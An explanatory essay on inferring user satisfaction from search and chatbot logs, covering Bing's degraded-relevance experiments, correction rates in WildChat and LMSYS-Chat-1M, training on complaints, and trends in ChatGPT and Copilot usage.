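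The wording of the queries helped to distinguish successful long searches from failed ones. People kept typing much the same words in failed tasks but picked up new terms along the way in successful ones. For example, one user learned the word "powerprep" from a web page and searched for it next. For other users, all the simple signals were misleading at once. Someone who looks up "how tall is" one celebrity after another types similar queries in quick succession and clicks on nothing, yet may be satisfied every time.

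### Watching the screen instead

Many abandoned searches have no next query, and more of them are probably successes on phones. Williams and colleagues tried to tell good abandonment from bad by how people moved around the results page. Their software recorded what was on the phone's screen and for how long, and estimated the reading time for each item from the share of the screen it filled. An answer that took up half the screen for six seconds would get three seconds of reading time.

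Users who spent more time reading a direct answer, relative to its area on the screen, tended to be more satisfied. Those who swiped more, or whose screens showed more of the ordinary results, tended to be less satisfied. Total time on the page did not correlate with satisfaction, presumably because people linger both when they are reading and when they are lost. Each of the correlations was weak, so the researchers combined dozens of such measures in a model.

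A model using only gestures was 70 percent accurate on 461 queries without clicks from a study with 60 participants. Using signals from the queries and the session instead gave 73 percent, and using both gave 75 percent. The researchers also had crowd workers label 3,895 queries from a digital assistant's logs, on which the combined model was 68 percent accurate. The crowd workers' kappa was only 0.46, which means the model was trained on labels that people often disagreed about.

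The most useful comparison for chat is the researchers' "optimistic rule", which counts a search without clicks as a success unless the user rephrases it. The rule scored 61 percent in the study and 53 percent on the assistant's logs. Calling every search without clicks a failure would have scored higher, at 68 and 55 percent. In both datasets, fewer than half of the searches that the optimistic rule counted as successes were actually successful.

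The figures from the 60 participants favour any method that looks for rephrasing. The participants rated whole tasks, and the researchers then marked the last query of a satisfying task as good and every earlier one as bad, so a query that the user rephrased was a failure by definition. The crowd workers judged individual queries, but they also saw the next query in the session, which may have influenced their judgments.

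Williams and colleagues deliberately left some useful signals out of their main model. Whether the page contained a weather box, for instance, helped predict satisfaction, and adding such signals raised the accuracy to 78 and 70 percent. But the search engine controls whether a weather box appears, so an engine tuned to raise its predicted satisfaction could learn to show more of them, whatever people had asked. Microsoft had met the same problem at Bing. In a preface to Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*, Harry Shum, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that no perfect measure of satisfaction exists, and that the choice of substitute strongly affects the results a powerful learning system returns.

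### The bug that improved Bing's numbers

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave some users very poor results, yet two of the measures that Microsoft's executives used to judge the search engine improved. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the ads looked relevant next to the bad results.

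One of Bing's main business goals was its share of all searches, and so it wanted more queries. Kohavi and colleagues break the monthly number of queries into three parts:

users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of activity that ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. Suppose that 1,000 users have ten sessions a month with two queries in each, which makes 20,000 queries. If a bug forces people to type 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22,000. If the poor results later put people off, so that they come back nine times a month instead of ten, it falls to 19,800. The number of queries rises first and drops only when the harm has reached people's habits. (These numbers are invented.)

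The number of users isn't a useful measure in an experiment, because the experimenters set the size of each group. Queries per session can mislead, because a rise may mean that people have to work harder, and a fall may mean that they find things faster or give up sooner. Kohavi and colleagues want this number to be low only if users complete their tasks, and a log doesn't directly record whether they do.

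Bing made the remaining measure, sessions per user, a key part of the metric for its experiments, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. Someone who needs four attempts in quick succession to find a bus timetable adds three unnecessary queries but no extra session.

### Worse results on purpose

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment that tested whether people return less often after bad results. It ran on a large commercial search engine for 47 days in early 2011 and covered 2.2 million users. A random half of them got results from an older, inferior ranking system.

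Queries per session went up by more than 2 percent on the first day. Sessions per user also went up for the first three days and then declined, but the shortfall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A company that had ended the experiment after three days might have concluded that people liked the worse results.

Most of these users barely noticed the change, because the top three results were often the same in both groups. Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at about 5,000 people in each group who, from the third week on, had searched for something where the old system did much worse. Among those who got the bad results, daily sessions soon fell by 5 percent compared with the other group, and by 20 percent at the lowest point. These people typed more queries than before for about a week, then fewer.

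The users who got bad results also changed what they searched for. Beforehand, about 40 percent of their queries were navigational, meaning searches for a site they already had in mind, such as Facebook. By day 40 the share was as high as 64 percent. Their queries were longer in the first week and then got shorter. The share of queries that led to a click dropped at first and then climbed back to about the level of the group with good results.

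The ranking stayed as bad as before, but clicks recovered because the same people had moved to searches that even a poor engine could handle (a composition effect). This doesn't mean that they accepted worse results for harder questions. They may have taken those to another search engine or given up on them, and a log from one engine can't show which. Song and colleagues could tell that the recovery was misleading only because they knew the results were worse and had a second group for comparison.

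Sessions per user was a more reliable measure of quality than clicks, though it was slow to show changes. It also gave poor early warning, since a person's past session counts predicted whether they would search more or less the following week about as well as a coin toss. A model that added clicks, query lengths and other behaviour was right 72 percent of the time.

Google's experience seems to have been similar, judging by posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025. Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who had set up experiments of this kind, objected to how a court had used them in an antitrust case. He wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse, that short-term and long-term usage can move in opposite directions, and that Google tries to count extra searches for the same task as a negative. He gave no figures and was defending his employer. He also attributed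 20 years of complaints that Google was getting worse mostly to rising expectations.

### From search to chat

The warning against reading silence as satisfaction applies at least as strongly to chat. A chat assistant is meant to finish the job inside the conversation, so almost none of its answers should need a click. Some assistants link to sources, but a user who clicks may be checking the answer, so a click isn't a reliable sign of success.

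Repeated requests should still be good evidence of failure in chat, but the method used to find them in search logs will need changes. Each query in these studies was a separate search, so a dissatisfied user usually had to retype most of the words. In chat, the shop owner who got weekly totals can write "by month, please", which shares almost no words with her first message. Many chat users also continue the same task within seconds because the answer was useful. A rule based on similar wording and short gaps would miss her complaint, and the short gaps would make ordinary follow-ups look like signs of failure.

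A company that rewards its teams for more messages per conversation could easily repeat Bing's mistake with query counts. That number can rise because people enjoy the assistant or because they have to correct it, and the company would reward its teams in both cases.

Sessions per user is a weaker measure for chat than for search, because a searcher can compare results. If two sites on a results page give different opening hours for a museum, the searcher has a reason to doubt both. Searchers can also pass over poor results, as they did in *Fading Away* (2013), another experiment with a deliberately degraded search system, so the answers they picked were better than the list as a whole. A chat user usually sees only one answer, often in the same confident tone whether it is right or wrong.

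Searchers can also repeat a query on a rival engine in a few seconds, and Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which 70 percent of searchers used more than one engine. A chat user can paste a question into another assistant, but if the conversation is long, the new assistant won't have the files and earlier explanations, so the comparison takes more effort.

A person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to stay away. If the shop owner trusts a sales total that is forty euros short, she will come back the next day just as she would after a correct one. Return visits, like corrections, therefore reflect only the faults that users notice. Their one advantage is that they can reflect faults discovered later. If her accountant finds the error in March, she may use the assistant less from then on, even if she never returns to the old chat to complain.

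The change in what people searched for may matter even more in chat, where people can make a much wider range of requests. After two bad scripts, the shop owner might use the assistant only for polite letters to suppliers. She would then correct it less often, even though its scripts were no better and she read just as carefully as before. To detect this, a company would have to compare the same users' answers within one kind of task and count how many users had stopped bringing that task.

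## Public chat logs: finding corrections and rephrased requests

Outside AI companies, researchers who study corrections mostly use WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two datasets come from websites that people visited for different reasons, so a correction may not mean the same thing in both.

### Two free chat sites

For WildChat, the Allen Institute for AI put two chatbots on the hosting site Hugging Face, each running a different GPT model. Zhao and colleagues collected the chats from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. About 41 percent of the conversations have more than one user message. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62 percent of first requests were for help with writing and 7 percent were about code. The users were hardly typical, since free and anonymous access may have attracted people who wanted to try forbidden requests (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026).

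WildChat is also a poor source for trends. The GPT-4 chatbot had no traffic from July to October 2023 because its budget had run out, but from January 2024 it drew more conversations than the GPT-3.5 chatbot. A fall in corrections between those two periods could come from the change of model alone. The later release runs to July 2025 but contains huge spikes in daily traffic, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used only conversations before September 2024 to avoid activity that mostly wasn't conversation.

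Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the chats in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from April to August 2023 on a site with 25 models. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two of their choice, or compare two anonymous models picked at random. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model, and under 1 percent were with GPT-4. Most requests were about coding and software.

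Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Someone who writes "are you sure?" on such a site may want to see whether the model backs down, even if the answer was fine. Zheng and colleagues also deliberately left duplicates in the data, and suspect that scripts sent some of the near-identical messages. If a script sent the same complaint many times, counting every copy would overstate how often users complained.

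### From messages to a rate

To calculate the rate of corrections in such a collection, researchers choose a unit, define categories, label the messages, check the labels and divide the number of corrections by a chosen total. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) did all of this for WildChat in *WildFeedback*.

They labeled each user message separately. This links a complaint to a particular answer, whereas a label on a whole conversation doesn't show which answer failed. The link can be wrong, because a user may object in their sixth message to something in the second answer.

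Their categories were nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, adapted from a project that used GPT-4 to analyze chats users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The signs of dissatisfaction include pointing out a factual error, asking for a revision and leaving the assistant's question unanswered, though a user who ignores an offer of storage tips after getting a soup recipe may just not want any. Signs of satisfaction include thanks, jokes and sharing personal details.

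Shi and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the definitions and each conversation, and asked it to list every label that applied to each user message. To check the results, four experts labelled 50 conversations by hand, with at least two experts on each, and settled disagreements by discussion. When GPT-4o labelled a message as dissatisfied, the experts agreed 83 percent of the time (its *precision*). But it found only 48 percent of the messages that the experts had labelled as dissatisfied (its *recall*). The task was also hard for the experts, whose agreement with each other on dissatisfaction had a kappa of 0.54.

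Researchers can use these two figures to correct GPT-4o's count of dissatisfied messages. It labelled 27,711 messages as dissatisfied. If 83 percent of those labels were right, and the correctly labelled messages made up 48 percent of all dissatisfied messages, the real total was about 47,700. This correction relies on only 50 conversations, and it may not hold for a later period. If users began to complain in politer terms that the model detected less often, recall could fall from 48 to 36 percent. The count would then drop by a quarter, even if people complained as often as before.

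Last comes the denominator. The 27,711 messages came from 13,582 conversations. In total, Shi and colleagues labelled 148,715 conversations with more than one user message, which held 628,467 utterances. If all of those were user messages, the same labels give four different rates:

| What is counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a dissatisfied message | Conversations with several user messages | 9.1% |
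| Conversations with a dissatisfied message | All conversations (estimate) | 3.7% |
| Dissatisfied messages | All user messages in these conversations | 4.4% |
| Dissatisfied messages | User messages after the first | 5.8% |

The estimate assumes that 41 percent of all conversations had several user messages, as in WildChat as a whole. If people sent twice as many one-message requests and changed nothing else, the rate for all conversations would fall from 3.7 to 2.4 percent, while the other three would stay the same. If satisfied users started having longer chats, both message rates would fall, even with the same number of complaints.

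The rate also depends on which conversations were excluded. Before drawing their sample of 100,000 conversations, Potts and Sudhof removed explicit and adversarial ones and those in which the assistant immediately refused the request. Users may well complain more often than average in such conversations.

### Feedback turn by turn

Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Their categories, from a 2024 paper by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, are praise and four kinds of negative feedback. In the negative kinds, the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong and explains how to fix it, says only that it is wrong, or asks for something it left out.

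| User message | Feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M | Feedback in WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Negative feedback was common in the later messages, and praise was rare. People who got what they wanted early have often left by the fifth message, so those who remain are more likely to be having trouble. The increase in negative feedback therefore doesn't show that answers get worse as a chat goes on.

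These percentages are also much too high for the collections as a whole. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset of chats that contained feedback. The WildChat conversations were drawn at random, but there were only 34, and a few long ones supplied nearly half of the messages. Even so, 88 percent for the second message is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' labels, which show dissatisfaction in 9 percent of conversations. Praise and missed complaints explain some of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in what each group counted as feedback.

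Liu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, could do the labelling. On short excerpts, it found 69 percent of the feedback and raised no false alarms. It did badly on whole conversations. Human labellers found feedback in 67 percent of the messages, and the model flagged 36 percent of those messages and 47 percent of the rest. Because it flagged messages without feedback more often, a real drop in feedback would slightly raise its count.

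The model did somewhat better on a test that had it sort messages into negative feedback, praise or neither. It found 58 percent of the negative messages, but only 30 percent of the messages it labelled negative were actually negative. The published tables also give inconsistent figures for how common feedback was in the hand-labelled conversations. The counts by turn put it at 83 percent of messages after the first, the earlier test at 67 percent, and the weighted averages from the three-way test imply only about 25 percent. I wouldn't trust any of these figures as an estimate of how often users give feedback.

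### The requests behind complaints and praise

Liu and colleagues next asked whether poorly written requests led to the negative feedback. They scored about 1,000 random requests, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 that led to praise on seven qualities, such as being specific or requiring technical accuracy. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, on a scale from 0 to 1, random requests averaged 0.31, those that led to negative feedback 0.23, and those that led to praise 0.18. Corrections on that site could therefore become rarer because people learn to write better requests, even if the assistant stays the same. In WildChat, all three averages were between 0.31 and 0.33. That could mean there is no link, or that labelling errors by GPT-4o-mini, which Liu and colleagues used to find the feedback, hid it.

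Praised requests scored low because many came from people who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, since they made up less than 3 percent of answers in every group, whether users had complained, praised or done neither.

### Can a model learn from complaints?

If complaints point to real faults, a model trained on them should improve. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write better versions of the answers that users had complained about, then trained smaller models to prefer the new versions. One of these models, Phi 3, went from 24.3 to 34.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. But Phi 3 also reached 32.5 percent when it learned from GPT-4o's answers to a standard set of requests, with no user feedback, so most of the gain probably came from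 GPT-4o's writing.

Liu and colleagues tried to isolate what the complaints contribute. GPT-4o-mini rewrote three sets of answers: random ones, ones that had drawn negative feedback, and the latter again with the complaint in view. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. These are the scores for the WildChat data:

| Training answers | Vicuna, short questions | Vicuna, harder requests | Mistral, harder requests |
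|---|---|---|---|
| Random, rewritten | 6.19 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Complained about, rewritten | 6.38 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complained about, rewritten with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved Vicuna's performance on short questions but worsened both models' performance on the harder requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already say what they want in the harder requests, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. Poor labels may also have contributed, if most of the messages that GPT-4o-mini labeled negative were not actually negative.

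Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, got better results by building their training data around complaints, which were more common than praise. In the version of the WildFeedback data they used, 12 percent of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5 percent contained satisfaction. Each training pair consists of an answer that drew a complaint and a new answer that the model in training writes after seeing the complaint. The model learns to prefer its new answer, and the process repeats. After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the harder requests rose from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method, which used answers that had satisfied users as the good examples, lowered the score to 37.9. However, those answers came from 2023 versions of ChatGPT, so a newer model may have had little to learn from them.

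The 12 and 5 percent describe what users wrote, not how they felt. Suppose 80 percent of users were satisfied and one in 16 of them said so, while 60 percent of the dissatisfied users complained. The log would show the same figures, with more complaints than praise even though most users were satisfied.

### Faults that models miss

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are useful and that earlier tests scored them badly. They started with OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, maths and logic. Another model inserted faults in these answers by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. This produced 2,000 faulty answers, each paired with a short complaint of the kind a user might type. A large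 model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised every answer once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from public chats.

| Share of faults fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted faults, small model | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
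| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

Even the single word "wrong" as feedback raised the small model's score on planted faults from 49 to almost 60 percent. But when a stronger model judged two revisions of each answer that had drawn a real complaint, one made with the complaint and one without, it more often preferred the one made without. In 215 of these cases, the large model had fixed the fault only when given the complaint, and the judge picked the fixed version just 34 percent of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favored improvements in style, and they think this explains why Liu and colleagues saw so little benefit.

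The results for planted faults are more reliable than those for real complaints. Agreement between a human checker and the model that judged whether a fault was fixed had a kappa of 0.81 for planted faults, but only 0.24 for real complaints. With real complaints, a revision could also count as a success for obeying a user who was wrong.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only complaints that, if addressed, would improve the answer for anyone with the same question. A model classified 48 percent of complaints this way. Most of the rest were personal, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A user who learns to put "vegan" in the first message will send fewer corrections even if the assistant hasn't changed.

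The judge's errors also matter when a model grades answers to help explain a fall in corrections. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of answers in which only one had the fault fixed. It chose the fixed answer 88 percent of the time when it had been able to fix the fault unaided, but 72 percent of the time when it had needed the complaint. A model grader is therefore more likely to miss the faults for which user reports are most useful.

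### Refinement or follow-up?

Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, propose a simpler way to use the user's next message. A language model classifies it as either a "refinement", which is an attempt to fix a failed answer, or a "follow-up", which they define narrowly as a message showing that the user's goal was met. Refinements count against the assistant and follow-ups count in its favour. Training then makes answers that lead to refinements less likely.

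Suppose a best man asks for a wedding speech, likes the draft, and asks for a warmer ending. His message looks like a refinement, but he might not have sent it if the draft had been hopeless. Shi and colleagues label this "getting there". They count it as a sign of satisfaction that can appear alongside signs of dissatisfaction, a combination that a scheme with two opposite classes can't record.

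The classifier makes the reverse error when a student gives up. She asks for a spreadsheet formula that splits addresses into columns, and it fails. She decides to split them by hand and asks how to sort the table by surname. The classifier labels this a new question on the same task and counts it as a success for the assistant.

Together, these errors can make a worse assistant look better. Suppose half of the users with a promising draft refine it and the other half move on to the next question. A quarter of those with a hopeless draft ask for a fix, half move on and a quarter close the chat. An assistant that writes 60 promising drafts in 100 gets 40 refinements (including requests for fixes) and 50 follow-ups, so 44 percent of the next messages are refinements. One that writes 40 gets 35 refinements and 50 follow-ups, or 41 percent.

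Later messages can settle some cases, for instance if the best man writes that the new ending is perfect. But users seldom confirm that a revision worked. Wang and colleagues found more than 10,000 conversations that contained dissatisfaction, but only 491 in which it turned into satisfaction after a revision.

### Regenerated answers

Regenerations need separate treatment because the user clicks a button without writing a message. The published descriptions of WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M list no field for regenerations, so researchers depend on companies that record these clicks.

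*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) used records from Chai, a platform where people chat with fictional characters. Users could regenerate any response they were unhappy with, and the researchers used these retries as labels to train a model that predicts how engaging a response is. They also tried conversation length and star ratings as labels. Ratings are more explicit, but according to Wang and colleagues, only 1 to 3 percent of users give explicit feedback.

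Users can retry for different reasons, but the log contains the same event. On Chai, a user may have found the response dull, or may have enjoyed the scene and wanted to see another way it could go. On a general assistant, someone who needs a name for a bakery might regenerate a good list five times for more ideas, and someone else might regenerate an answer just to see whether it changes.

Suppose that users regenerate 50 of 1,000 answers, 30 out of curiosity or for variety and 20 because the answer was bad. If the assistant gives half as many bad answers, the total falls to 40. The total also falls to 40 if the answers are no better but users regenerate only 20 out of curiosity or for variety, perhaps because the button is no longer new.

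Companies could separate these motives better by looking at one kind of task at a time. A regeneration is stronger evidence of a fault when the user asked for a date or a working script than when they asked for a slogan. If the interface lets users return to an earlier version, companies could also check which version they continue from. Someone who views three answers and goes back to the first probably had no serious complaint about it. For the remaining cases, a company could ask a small random sample of users, right after they press the button, why they did so.

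## ChatGPT and Copilot: trends over time

OpenAI has reported that users' reactions to ChatGPT's answers became more favourable over time. Microsoft researchers have followed individual Copilot users over several months but did not count their complaints.

### More Good than Bad

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one user message at random from each. GPT-5 then labelled each exchange Good, Bad or Unknown, based on signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message. The paper calls this measure Interaction Quality. Good was about three times as common as Bad in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

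The ratio can rise even if complaints don't fall. If 100 in every 1,000 users complain in both years, and the number who sound pleased rises from 300 to 400, the ratio rises from three to four. People also used ChatGPT more for conversation over this period. Messages that only express a view or a feeling rose from just under 8 percent of the total to 13.8 percent. People who chat with an assistant may thank it more often.

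OpenAI published the instructions for its other classifiers but not for this one, so outsiders can't tell how it labels borderline cases, such as a request for a longer version of a story.

### How well the labels match people's judgement

Chatterji and colleagues tested the classifiers by comparing three people's labels for 149 WildChat messages with each other and with the model's labels. The table gives the average kappa between pairs of raters, and the kappa between the model and the label most raters chose.

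| What they labelled | Raters with each other | Model with most raters |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work or not | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Topic | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Good, Bad or Unknown | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The three raters barely agreed on Interaction Quality. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.13, and it fell to 0.10 when the model was added as a fourth. The model's agreement with the raters was 0.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.27, so the true value could be close to chance.

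The raters had a harder job than the model because they didn't see the assistant's answer. They saw only the user's message, a one-sentence summary of the earlier conversation and the user's next message. Chatterji and colleagues left the answer out because answers tend to be long and can take an expert to judge. Without it, a rater can hardly tell whether "no, the second one" corrects the assistant or answers its question. But the three raters disagreed even though they all had the same material, so their majority label was unreliable, and even an excellent model might have scored badly against it. The test therefore failed to validate the measure, but it didn't show that the model's labels were wrong.

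Chatterji and colleagues kept the measure. They argue that the low kappas mainly show how hard it is to infer a user's hidden satisfaction from text alone.

Later work also found dissatisfaction hard to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested models on messages from users who had reported whether they were dissatisfied. The measure was precision averaged over every level of recall, on which a perfect model would score 100 percent. In the English chats, 17.8 percent of the labels were "dissatisfied", so random guessing would score 17.8 percent. The best models scored up to 15 points higher, or about 33 percent. This makes OpenAI's low kappas less surprising, but it doesn't make OpenAI's labels more accurate.

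### What the thumbs ratings add

Chatterji and colleagues also compared the labels with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 60,000 answers, each of which the user had followed with another message. Thumbs-up made up 86 percent of the ratings. The model's label was Good 9.5 times as often as Bad after a thumbs-up, and about as often as Bad after a thumbs-down.

In a hypothetical set of 100 rated answers, 86 have a thumbs-up and 14 have a thumbs-down. If we assume for simplicity that the model labels every answer Good or Bad, it will label 7 of the 14 disliked answers Bad, along with about 8 of the 86 liked ones. A Bad label thus raises the chance that the user disliked the answer from 14 percent to about 46 percent, but slightly more than half of the Bad labels fall on answers that users liked.

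Some of these cases may not be errors, because a user can like a draft, click thumbs-up and then ask for a different ending. People who click the buttons are also a small, self-selected group, and Chatterji and colleagues warn that they may not represent other users.

Errors of this size don't create a trend by themselves. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the sampled period, so the same model labelled the older and newer messages. If its error rates also stayed constant, the ratio would understate the improvement. At the error rates from the thumbs data, a ratio of three corresponds to 38 percent of users being dissatisfied, and a ratio of four to 26 percent.

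However, the error rates may have changed. If the share of dissatisfied users stayed at 38 percent but those users complained more mildly, so that the model labelled 37 percent of their messages Bad instead of half, the ratio would also rise from three to four. The rise in Good labels probably reflects a real change in what people wrote to ChatGPT, but that change could be that more users were satisfied or that dissatisfied users complained more mildly.

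### Conversations that stop

The classifier relies on the user's next message, so it can't assess an answer that ended the conversation. This excludes both people who left with the recipe they wanted and people who gave up.

The ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users who write back after an answer can rise without anyone becoming more satisfied. Suppose 300 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied users write back. If a quarter of the dissatisfied users start to leave without replying, 75 remain and the ratio rises from three to four, about as much as ChatGPT's did.

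Missing replies can also hide an improvement. Users who once wrote "great, now add a shopping list" have no reason to write back if the recipe already includes one. If better answers cut satisfied replies from 300 to 240 and dissatisfied ones from 100 to 80, the ratio between them stays at three to one.

### A different mix of topics

Even with perfect labels and a reply to every answer, the ratio could change because people ask for different things. This is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from a different mix of users or tasks, with no change within any group. Here are two invented topics, with the remaining messages labelled Unknown:

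| | Good per 100 messages | Bad per 100 messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 70 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Topic B | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
| All messages, if A makes up 20% | 46 | 18 | 2.6 |
| All messages, if A makes up 50% | 55 | 15 | 3.7 |

If topic A grows from 20 to 50 percent of messages, the overall ratio rises from 2.6 to 3.7, even though users' satisfaction with each topic is unchanged. If A then shrinks back to 20 percent, the overall ratio can fall from 3.7 to 3.0 even though both topics improve, A to 72 Good and 9 Bad, and B to 42 Good and 18 Bad.

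The ratio varies about as much between the real topics as between the invented ones. On ChatGPT it was above 7 for self-expression, which includes small talk, personal reflection and role play, 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for multimedia, which is mostly making and analysing images. Users can see at once that a drawn hand has six fingers but may take months to discover that advice about a marriage was bad, so these ratios don't show that ChatGPT was four times better at self-expression than at multimedia.

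The mix of topics also changed a good deal between July 2024 and July 2025:

| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |
| Self-expression and other (the remainder) | about 7% | about 11% |

These figures give a rough upper limit on how much the change in topics could have lowered the overall Bad share. The decline of technical help and the growth of multimedia largely cancel out, because both topics draw many Bad labels. The effect is largest if writing had the same Bad share as technical help (27 percent, excluding Unknowns) and if seeking information and the remainder had the same share as self-expression (12.5 percent). The new mix would then lower the overall Bad share by about 1.5 points. The actual fall was about 5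 points, so the shift between these broad topics probably explains less than a third of it.

This estimate assumes that every topic draws Good and Bad labels equally often. If people express feelings about the answer more often in small talk than in other chats, the effect could be somewhat larger. The estimate also misses shifts within a topic. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help shrank because programmers moved to specialised coding tools. If those with the hardest problems left first, the remaining requests were easier.

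The users changed as well. ChatGPT's message volume grew more than fivefold in that year, because new users joined and existing ones sent more messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that newcomers explain little of the fall in the share of work-related messages, since that share fell almost as fast among early users as it did overall. The paper has no such comparison for Interaction Quality, so part of the rise may have come from newcomers who are easier to please.

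### Following the same Copilot users

Newcomers made a large difference on Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), whose study *Adopt ≠ Adapt* also covers WildChat, examined logs from January to September 2024 from Bing Copilot, the assistant attached to Microsoft's search engine. They excluded everyone who had used it before April, so that most of the remaining users would be new. They then sampled 11,905 of the remaining users, about 250 for each number of active days from 1 to 49 and about 250 with 50 or more, and kept all 812,650 of their conversations. For comparison, they sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day between April and September.

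Individual users changed little between the first and last quarter of their active days. Their messages became 6 to 10 percent more complex, measured by sentence length, and their rate of completed tasks rose by 0 to 2 percent. The changes in the daily samples were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users already behaved differently from light users in their first conversations, so they had not learned their habits gradually.

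The number of messages per conversation rose by about half in the daily samples, but fell slightly over time among users active on 11 to 25 days. A company that saw only the overall rise might wrongly assume that conversations had grown longer for all its users, either because they had learned to hold longer ones or because they now had to correct the assistant more often.

To find the source of the larger changes, Hicke and Tomlinson took people who used Copilot on only one to four days and grouped them by when they first appeared. The later arrivals already behaved like the later population. The way Hicke and Tomlinson chose users probably inflated the trend in the daily samples, because everyone in the data was new on 1 April, but by September many conversations came from heavy users who had joined in the spring and stayed. Comparing only light users avoids that problem and still shows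 a change in the same direction.

The completion rate should be read with more caution. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the assistant had finished the user's task, and Hicke and Tomlinson checked 300 WildChat conversations by hand. They agreed with each other on 62 percent, with a kappa of 0.25, while the model's kappa was 0.29 with one researcher and 0.12 with the other. Many disagreements were about chats without a real task, such as a user typing "Hi" and getting a greeting back. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore read the measure mainly as a sign of how concrete the user's task was. The small rise within users may mean that they learned to ask for something definite, rather than that the answers improved.

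### How typical WildChat's users are

Hicke and Tomlinson warn against treating WildChat's users as typical. WildChat's conversations resembled those of Copilot's heaviest users more than those of its light users, in both subject and purpose. Even among people who used WildChat's chatbots on ten days or fewer, 21.6 percent of conversations were about creative writing and 14.5 percent about programming, compared with 3.5 and 5.1 percent among light Copilot users. Travel was five times as common a subject on Copilot.

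Potts and Sudhof found that skilled users were much more likely than unskilled ones to object openly when an answer failed. If WildChat attracted experienced people, its logs probably contain more corrections per fault than those of an ordinary assistant, and failures that users don't mention may be more common elsewhere than in WildChat.

Bing Copilot is also a skewed basis for comparison. In spring 2024, 62 percent of its conversations were simple factual lookups, as one would expect from an assistant attached to a search engine. On ChatGPT in July 2024, only 14 percent of messages were requests for information, and 36 percent were about writing. The two studies sort messages differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but WildChat may have been closer to ChatGPT than to Copilot in its mix of uses at the time.

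The automated traffic in WildChat is a more serious problem. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39 percent of the larger release came from templates, meaning long openings that at least 100 conversations shared word for word. The most common one, with about 200,000 conversations, told the model to play a chatty character in a gaming group. Scripted conversations don't include complaints about bad answers, and most of this traffic came after September 2024. Corrections per conversation over the whole release would therefore drop sharply at that point, even if human users complained as much as before.

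### Habits that settle early

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that people also change little in how they phrase requests. In 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, they separated what each person asked for from the wording around it. In "please write a poem about rain", the poem is the request and "please" is part of the wording.

Regular users kept bringing new kinds of request, about two in every three sessions. Their wording settled within about five sessions, after which they mostly reused two to four patterns. Users who had written "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. Each user kept to their own way of asking, and they did not converge on a shared best one.

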